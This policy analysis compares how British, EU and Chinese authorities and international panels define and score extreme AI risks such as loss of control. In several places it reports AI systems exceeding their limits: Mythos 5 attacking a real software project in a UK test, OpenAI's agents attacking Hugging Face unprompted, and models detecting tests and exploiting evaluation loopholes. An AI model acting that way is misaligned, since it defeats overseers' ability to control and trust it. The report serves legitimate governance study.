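UK AISI, part of DSIT, has studied this second kind of attacker more closely than any other British body. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

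The new name suggested a move towards misuse, and the announcement put misuse first. But the institute kept its research on whether models can act autonomously, how to control them and how to align them with human intentions. In July 2025 it announced an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The American institute's new mandate that year favoured "demonstrable" risks, while the British institute continued to study loss of control as a separate subject.

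UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of tests. By then leading models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Success rates on simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The institute did not claim that models could spread through the real internet or were trying to.

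Its 2026 test of Mythos 5, in which the model attacked a real software project, provided evidence that the model might exceed its instructions. The earlier results had mostly shown what models could do if someone asked.

These findings give some reason to doubt the claim that loss of control cannot be scored. British officials assess the risk of a terrorist attack by combining estimates of intent, capability and vulnerability. They could similarly estimate how often a frontier model oversteps its limits, whether it could do damage when it does, and whether anybody would notice and stop it. UK AISI already has some evidence on each. The resulting estimate would be rough, since misbehaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, and future models may differ from those tested. But officials already score risks that depend on guesses about foreign governments' intentions.

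The public documents show no such use of the institute's results. The Chronic Risks Analysis lists the institute among the government's "example mitigations" for AI, but the evidence in the chapter comes mostly from other sources. The classified assessment may draw on the institute much more. DSIT would be the natural owner of an AI risk and has the institute's staff at hand. But it is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow, so an independent panel would be especially useful in reviewing its scores.

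### Criticism from Parliament

The question to Jarvis implied that ministers had neglected the most extreme danger from AI. A witness whose evidence Parliament has published made nearly the opposite criticism, at least about legislation. The government had promised a bill on frontier models, which it said would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be so narrow that it would do nothing about the effects of systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

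Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who introduced his own AI bill in 2023, wants a law that covers all sectors. In February 2026, he criticised the current approach as "wait and see", voluntary and limited to some sectors (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). Lord Harper, a minister in the previous Conservative government, disagreed in a Lords debate that June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and preferred to have existing regulators apply a set of principles, balancing them against their duties to support growth and innovation.

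At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that new legal powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation. In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was mainly concerned about harm to human rights, so its case for a regulator does not depend on any estimate of catastrophic risk.

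The government had so far relied on existing regulators, each in its own field. On 7 September, a week before the committee's call, it had published an update on AI policy that listed no bill on frontier models. A law could help with the risk assessment if it required developers to report serious incidents, because risk owners would then have data on how often AI systems escape their limits. But the Cabinet Office and DSIT can write and score a loss-of-control scenario without a law, and according to Jarvis, DSIT has already written one.

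## How do EU and Chinese authorities define the gravest AI risks?

The European Union defines the gravest AI risks in a law, the AI Act of 2024, so no single official can rewrite the definition, whereas an American president can change the US definition by executive order. Chinese authorities describe extreme risks mainly in non-binding guidance, while most of their binding AI rules control what AI systems may tell users. Both name biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers.

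### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The Act's term for the gravest dangers is "systemic risk". Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reprints (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), sets three conditions:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
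2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model.

The definition refers to the market, even though it has to cover engineered pandemics, because of the limits on the Union's powers. EU legislators can regulate products sold across the Union, but national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators therefore had to describe a danger to society as a property of a product.

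The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, mentions chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", but also discrimination and false content. Systemic risk is therefore broader than catastrophic risk, and could include a manipulated election in which nobody dies.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

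Once legislators have settled on a definition, anyone who wants the government to act on a danger has to show that the danger fits it. Recital 110 lists the risks that "international approaches" had identified by 2024, including weapons, hacking, self-replication and problems of control. This summary of other people's concerns became a legal source for deciding which risks companies must assess.

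### How the Code's list changed between drafts

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but developers that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The experts published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). A third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text in July. The table compares the list in the first draft with the one in the final text.

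| Risk | First draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required, with disinformation and election interference as examples | Required, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Required | A possible source of other risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | An example to consider |
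| Child abuse images | Left as an open question | An example to consider |

The biggest fight was over discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The optional list also included major accidents and risks to privacy, democratic processes, critical infrastructure and financial stability. A finance ministry might have put financial stability first, as the US Treasury did when it saw what Mythos could do.

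In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, blamed the draft's shortcomings on a narrow reading of the EU AI Act. On that reading, a risk is systemic only if the abilities of the most advanced models cause it. Discrimination would not qualify, because old and small models can discriminate too.

Politicians who had negotiated the Act rejected this. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and five colleagues told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, that the drafters had confused which models face the law's strictest duties with which harms their developers must assess. A model's abilities or reach determine whether those duties apply, but the negotiators argued that any developer subject to them must assess every kind of systemic harm the Act names, including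 harm to rights and democracy. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not reflect this.

The Act's wording partly supports each side. It applies "specific" to the risk itself, which supports the narrow reading. But the same sentence lists fundamental rights among the things the risk could harm, so legislators must have thought that at least some harm to rights could be systemic. The negotiators' accounts are good evidence of what they intended, but a court would start with the text.

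Civil society groups were more concerned with the practical effect. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), they warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer chose to include, and that developers could withhold information about the rest. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that harm to rights depends on how developers train and adjust their models. If so, developers are better placed to find the problem than a firm that buys access later.

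Hugging Face staff objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft had kept two of the "most problematic" risk categories while reducing transparency, and said this would hurt smaller developers.

The final text is a compromise. Signatories must always assess the four required risks. They must also look for other risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes, but they decide which of these apply to their model. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, welcomed the provisions on rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. But he also joined other members of Parliament in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing risk.

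Three of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess match the three abilities in Biden's definition of a dangerous model. The fourth, harmful manipulation, covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion and deception. In the month the Commission published the Code, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that the US standards agency remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risk.

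The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. This definition is more exact than any in the public American and British assessments, but it sets no minimum severity. It covers both a model that its developer could not shut down for an afternoon and one that nobody could ever stop.

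### Who estimates the likelihood

The Code leaves the estimates to the companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer identifies the risks, judges how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

Each signatory company also sets its own "risk tiers", the levels at which it will add protections, and must justify them. It must estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached, and may give that estimate as a probability distribution. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, who could challenge an estimate that suits the company.

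The Code requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, but they need not agree on how large it is. For example, one developer might put the yearly chance of a serious loss of control at 1 in 10,000, while another puts it at 1 in 50 for a model with similar abilities. Although these estimates differ by a factor of 200, both developers could comply if they justified their methods and their reasons for finding the risk acceptable.

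The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, could notice the gap because it receives both companies' reports. But the experts who drafted the safety chapter doubted that it had the staff to follow the technology. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they complained that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there, and called for a foresight unit. They also wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

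They also worried about the computing threshold. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 developers, but by some estimates hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier, which follows the narrow reading of the Act. If officials apply that reading strictly, it has the strange effect that the duties no longer cover help with a sophisticated cyberattack once ordinary models can also provide it, although the danger has probably grown.

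Under the Code's rules on serious incidents, a developer may have to report a breach of fundamental rights even if it had no duty to include that harm on its original risk list. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure in which their model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. These deadlines probably reflect how quickly others need a warning. They don't rank harms by gravity, since companies get more time to report a death than an infrastructure disruption.

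The cybersecurity category includes a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The category applies whether or not a person ordered an attack, so it would cover an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. British risk officials have no equally obvious category for an attack that nobody ordered.

### Whether other EU bodies use the same list

The AI Office uses the Code's four risks because it checks whether companies have assessed them. In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state sits, accepted the Code as a way for companies to satisfy the Act. That decision did not require any government to say whether its own intelligence service rates loss of control as highly as a cyberattack.

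Members of the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that they think poses a systemic risk, and the Act does not limit them to the four risks in the Code. They could in principle issue an alert about a model that spreads discrimination at scale, though they would face the same argument about whether such a risk is specific to advanced abilities.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its police agency, Europol, start from attacks and crimes. ENISA's 2025 threat survey found that AI-supported phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money, made up more than 80 percent of the social engineering observed early that year. These are cheap, frequent attacks, whereas the Code's "cyber offence" means large and sophisticated ones. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime mostly treats AI as a tool for fraud, impersonation and child abuse images. It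 also raises the possibility of criminal networks run entirely by AI, the closest either report comes to describing an uncontrolled system.

The EU has a common list of four risks for companies but none for its own agencies. ENISA and Europol have no duty to rate those four risks, and each reports the dangers it finds in its own cases. The Code is not the Union's joint threat assessment, though it could easily be mistaken for one because it is the most detailed EU text on the subject.

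### China's AI safety frameworks

China's fullest official list of AI risks comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 and, a year later, released a second version with the national computer emergency response centre.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). CSET's translators choose between the two as they see fit, so a reader who sees "AI safety" in translation cannot tell from the term whether officials feared accidents or deliberate harm. The British and American governments signalled a change of emphasis when they removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but a Chinese ministry could make the same change while still using *anquan*.

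Sheehan and Singer (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in detail in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and its contributors included government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. It is probably good evidence of what China's AI specialists could agree to publish, but the contributors did not have equal say because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the project.

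Version 1.0 covered weapons and uncontrollable AI more briefly. Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers here to misuse, as the concern is that terrorists and extremists might obtain such knowledge through AI. Version 2.0 proposes keeping sensitive data out of training. Anyone searching official documents for "loss of control" would be wrong to count this passage as evidence that China fears uncontrollable AI.

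They discussed runaway machines in an appendix of principles. The first principle called for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. They also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch works only if somebody still operates the system. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, and a developer's switch would not stop those copies.

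The drafters warned that flaws in an open base model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. But they proposed only to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The same year, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, China's State Council praised a flourishing open-source ecosystem and urged nearly every industry to adopt AI. A regulator who wanted to restrict downloads of open models would have to oppose that policy.

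Version 2.0 also includes a method for grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the method into a formal standard.

### Emergency plans and the leadership

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan in February 2025. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order, such as terrorism and "mass incidents", according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*. The plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, as Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, pointed out in Time magazine that year. Local officials are expected to prepare for the risks it lists, but the listing doesn't show how likely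 the leadership thinks an AI disaster is.

In September 2025 TC260 issued more practical guidelines for incidents at generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and rank severity partly by business losses and the importance of the affected services. Forbidden political content can therefore trigger an emergency procedure, just as a hacked system can. Neither the EU's incident rules nor Britain's risk register treats political speech as grounds for an emergency response.

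Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he called for early warning and emergency response. Three months earlier, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had said in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. Both men presented safety as a condition for fast development, and neither described a particular catastrophe.

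Chinese officials repeated the theme in the five-year plan published in March 2026. The plan called for a risk management system covering AI's "full life-cycle", with safety monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). It also called for clearer responsibilities for developers, operators and users. The plan gives ministries a reason to seek money and write rules, but they can meet its goal without deciding whether they are monitoring for political content, hackers or escaped models.

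The year's binding rules in China addressed more immediate dangers. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, provides for AI risk monitoring in general terms. Rules on AI companions that imitate people took effect in July, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling humanlike custom agents before then. The companion rules led companies to withdraw products, which Framework 2.0's advice on circuit breakers did not require.

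### What different Chinese ministries stress

The CAC puts political content first in its binding rules. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of those rules to date, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs playing a smaller part. The national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also begins its catalogue of risks with content that violates "core socialist values". TC260 contributed to the standard, which took effect in November 2025. Yet bodies under the CAC have also produced the most detailed official Chinese discussion of loss of control.

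China's industry ministry (MIIT) is mainly interested in making AI work across the economy. Its *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), written with the cyberspace authorities and other agencies, sets out a plan for standards covering the technology and its uses. Safety and governance form one of seven groups of standards. For a ministry with this focus, the obvious danger is unreliable or incompatible products that slow adoption.

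China's science ministry approaches AI through research ethics. In 2021 an expert committee under the ministry issued norms saying that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. The ministry's rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require an extra expert review of highly autonomous systems used where health or safety is at risk. The ministry addressed a form of the loss-of-control problem early, though its rules concern individual research projects more than frontier models.

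The state security ministry, which runs China's main civilian intelligence service, warns mostly about foreigners. Its public notices on AI describe spies, leaks of secret documents through chatbots and hostile use of fake content. In August 2025 it warned that even a tiny share of false text in training data could make a model's answers more harmful. The American National Security Agency has a similar view of the threat, though each agency suspects the other's country.

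These differences are weak evidence that agencies see the dangers their own powers address, because the ministries' public texts serve different purposes. A warning to citizens about spies would not normally discuss self-replicating models, but the state security ministry's secret assessments may well do so.

### Concern or diplomacy?

Foreign readers disagree about whether Chinese officials mean what they write about extreme risks. In the introduction to its 2024 framework, TC260 says it wrote the document to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme that Xi launched in 2023, which gives some grounds for doubt. Both the 2024 framework and version 2.0 came with an official English translation. In announcing version 2.0, the CAC referred to governance across borders and benefits for all humanity, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases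 Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An expert in China Daily described version 2.0 as a way of aligning further with international norms.

Rivalry with the United States also gives China a reason to look responsible. Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance on 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House released its own plan, as ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes. The official text, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for prompt risk assessments and for sharing information about AI threats. Such calls are easy to make until somebody asks for the information, and China's agreement in 2026 to an AI dialogue with Washington may test whether it will provide it.

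Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was written mainly for Chinese readers. The authorities released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations meetings the following week, where they promoted a different initiative on spreading AI. The domestic work that followed the first framework also suggests that it was not meant only to impress foreigners. Within four months, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.

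China's record is less convincing as evidence of concern about extreme risks. Labelling helps the authorities control information, which they wanted to do anyway, so finished labelling standards are weak evidence of how much they fear a runaway system. A better sign would be a binding rule that requires developers to test whether a model tries to escape human control, and to delay a popular model that fails. This would be stronger evidence because the rule would burden Chinese companies and bring the government little praise abroad.

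Officials may also be sincere but have different worries from foreign safety researchers. Sheehan and Singer describe a fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". In a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily (2025), the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Officials who care only about stability could endorse that sentence, as could those who fear extinction. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, but that the technical detail may be a sign that its talk of safety is becoming less symbolic.

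### The two systems under the four tests

The EU and China agree most on which risks to list. Both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though China's Framework 2.0 also includes risks outside the Code's four, such as falling demand for labour. They appear to agree on manipulation, but their concerns differ. The Code reflects a concern that persuasive AI could undermine democratic processes, while Chinese regulators worry about political speech that the party has not approved. For example, Chinese regulators would consider a chatbot that urged Chinese users to vote in free elections dangerous, but EU regulators would not.

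Both sides trace loss of control partly to the system's own behaviour. On weapons, they focus on different stages of development, though a developer could sensibly follow both approaches. The Chinese drafters stress the dangerous knowledge in training data and want developers to exclude it. The Code's drafters focus on what the finished model can do for an attacker and want it tested with and without its safeguards.

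The EU ranks its four required risks above the others but not against one another. China's ranking has to be inferred from which concerns it has addressed with binding rules, and by that measure content ranks well above loss of control. But content rules are easier to write and enforce, and the CAC had long experience with them before generative AI appeared. The order in which China has made rules may therefore make its officials seem less worried about other risks than they are.

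Neither the EU nor the Chinese system includes an official estimate of likelihood. The Code leaves the estimate to each company, and none of the three factors in China's grading system is a probability. If TC260's grading scheme becomes mandatory, Chinese developers will have to sort their models by the same criteria, much as European law already requires developers to assess the same set of risks. Neither requirement would show whether regulators in Beijing and Brussels consider a model's escape equally likely. The AI Office could compare the estimates that companies send it, but the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

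## Do international panels and talks bring governments to one view?

The EU, China, the United States, the United Kingdom and 25 other countries signed the same statement about extreme AI risk in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. Governments have since backed a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and a United Nations panel, and the United States and China have opened talks of their own. These efforts have given officials shared terms and some shared evidence, but none has led a government to say how likely it thinks an AI catastrophe is.

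### What governments accepted at Bletchley

According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories thought the harm might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

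That gave 28 countries and the EU a short common list, so they did fairly well on the first of the four tests, but they made no progress on the second. The declaration does not attach a probability to "potential" or define "catastrophic". A government that feared human extinction within decades could sign it alongside one that had a long power cut in mind and thought even that unlikely. The signatories did not rank the dangers either. They wrote that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left each free to decide how serious the risks were.

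Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described a stronger agreement than the one on paper. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he listed dangers up to "even losing control of AI completely" and said the summit had agreed a statement on the nature of all of them. The statement's phrase, "issues of control", is much weaker and would cover a chatbot that ignored an instruction. Sunak had reason to make the agreement sound strong, because critics had told him he would never get one with China, and he had.

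### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Later summits covered more subjects, and different governments stayed out of different texts.

| Summit | Main subjects | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and control of frontier models | Every government present, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU on the ministers' statement; not China |
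| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest | About 60, including China; not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, skills and access to AI | More than 80, including the US, China and the UK |

The ministers in Seoul wrote the most specific text of the four. They described models that would give real help in making a chemical or biological weapon, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. It had accepted a vaguer description of the danger six months earlier, so it may have objected to something other than the description.

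Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. Signatures alone are therefore a poor guide to how seriously governments take AI risk, since China signed and Britain refused partly because it wanted more about security.

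The New Delhi declaration was not binding and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, so the United States could sign it while its delegation rejected global governance of AI. Summit declarations became easier to sign as the summits moved away from catastrophic risk. The long list of signatories in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that governments agree on the threat than the shorter list in 2023.

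### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley the governments also asked for a scientific assessment of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has chaired both full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the procedure:

1. More than 30 writers draft the text, and outside specialists review the early drafts.
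2. A combined draft goes to a panel of experts whom governments and international organisations have nominated, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
3. The writers and the chair decide which comments to accept.

The nominated experts only give technical feedback. They cannot veto a sentence, and the writing team has "full discretion" over the content. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, provide the secretariat. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The report makes no policy recommendations.

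By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This takes days of bargaining and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily claim later that it never accepted it. The AI report does not need government approval, which gives its writers more freedom but also lets governments praise it without accepting any particular finding.

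### Loss of control and biology in two editions

Both editions define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, but people could still stop them, so the episode would not meet this definition, though it might meet the EU code's wider one.

The International AI Safety Report reported a broad consensus in 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This was probably the most useful passage on the subject for policymakers, because it showed that experts had not settled the question.

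The 2026 summary repeats that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control, but it leaves out the range of expert opinion on that risk. It stresses newer evidence that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Bengio and colleagues do report disagreement on other topics, for example among economists about jobs. A minister who read only the two summaries might think that experts had come closer to agreeing about loss of control, but the second summary does not discuss how much they disagree.

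The evidence on biology changed more. The 2025 edition described experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access. It added that a real attempt would still need substantial expertise and resources. By the second edition, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

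A company might add safeguards because a test gave a worrying result, or because the test was too crude to rule out a danger. The 2026 summary acknowledges that it is still hard to tell how far practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, hold attackers back. The US Department of Homeland Security made much the same point about laboratory access in 2024. Two governments could accept every sentence on biology in the summary and still disagree about whether AI had made an attack twice as likely or hardly changed the odds.

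Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, leaving out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. This gave them more room for the gravest dangers, but it means nobody can use the report to compare those dangers with the omitted ones.

### Who backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries nominated experts for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 included China, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The United States had supported the first edition, but Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that it had declined to back the second.

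The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stress different things in their forewords. Narayan presents a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust and speed its adoption. Vaishnaw writes that for India and other developing countries safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he asks for fair access to computing power and data.

The report carries an official disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that supported it. Britain's own conduct supports this. The UK government hosts half the secretariat, owns the copyright and introduced the report with a minister's foreword. Five months later it published a National Risk Register that did not score AI. Backing the report did not commit the Cabinet Office to making any estimate of loss of control.

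The American absence is equally poor evidence of how the United States sees the threat. It might have stayed out because it disputed the findings, but it was also stepping back from international AI bodies in general. Its testing centre still checked whether AI models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the main dangers in the report.

### What the testing institutes share

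The institutes that test AI models have tried to agree on methods before conclusions. In November 2024, ten of them formed an international network in San Francisco, representing Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

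Singapore's institute led one of the network's joint exercises, to test whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants from eight countries and the EU, apparently without the United States, tested two models that anyone can download in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried to get the models to help with violent and non-violent crime, reveal private information or infringe intellectual property, sometimes using jailbreaks. A language model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked them.

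The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the gaps depended on the kind of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied by language. An institute that relied on the judge alone could therefore think a model was safe in one language because the judge had missed the bad answers.

Suppose such a test found that a model gave criminals useful advice twice as often in Kiswahili as in English. Kenya might reasonably keep the model out of public services, while Canada, with few Kiswahili speakers, might do nothing. Both governments would trust the same figures but disagree about how much harm the advice could do and who would suffer it, and more testing would not settle that.

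The exercise also tested nothing close to a catastrophic risk. Institutes can exchange prompts about fraud fairly freely, but a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, and governments would hesitate to send it to eight others. The network can therefore build shared evidence most easily on the harms least relevant to catastrophic risk. Peter Haas's account of expert communities might predict that the institutes' staff will come to think alike over time. So far they have shared measurement methods, which is less than he thought such a community needed.

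### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It must assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the UN panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The United States objected to who would assess AI and did not dispute any particular danger. Officials in Washington also disagreed among themselves that year about which agency should test models.

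In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven fields from AI science to child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can guarantee AI agents will follow instructions, according to *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

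The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs it with Bengio, called this a deliberately cautious approach. The approach makes each finding hard to dismiss, but experts disagree most about how likely the worst outcomes are, so requiring consensus tends to exclude the estimates that governments would need for the second test. American intelligence agencies face a similar problem, but they can add a dissent.

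The two chairs spoke more strongly than a consensus text could. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the sentence in full in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its editors were evidently comfortable publishing a foreign scientist's warning about uncontrolled AI, but that does not show that Beijing shares his view.

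The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report mostly review the same research, and Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. A government that treated their apparent agreement as coming from two independent assessments would overrate the evidence. The panel does add reach, because it sent its findings to all 193 member states, many of which cannot test a frontier model themselves. The findings went out before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's next report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

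### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but the agreement led to little else. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose as a "protocol" to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is the easiest danger for the two governments to agree on, because neither has to admit that its own models or conduct might be the problem.

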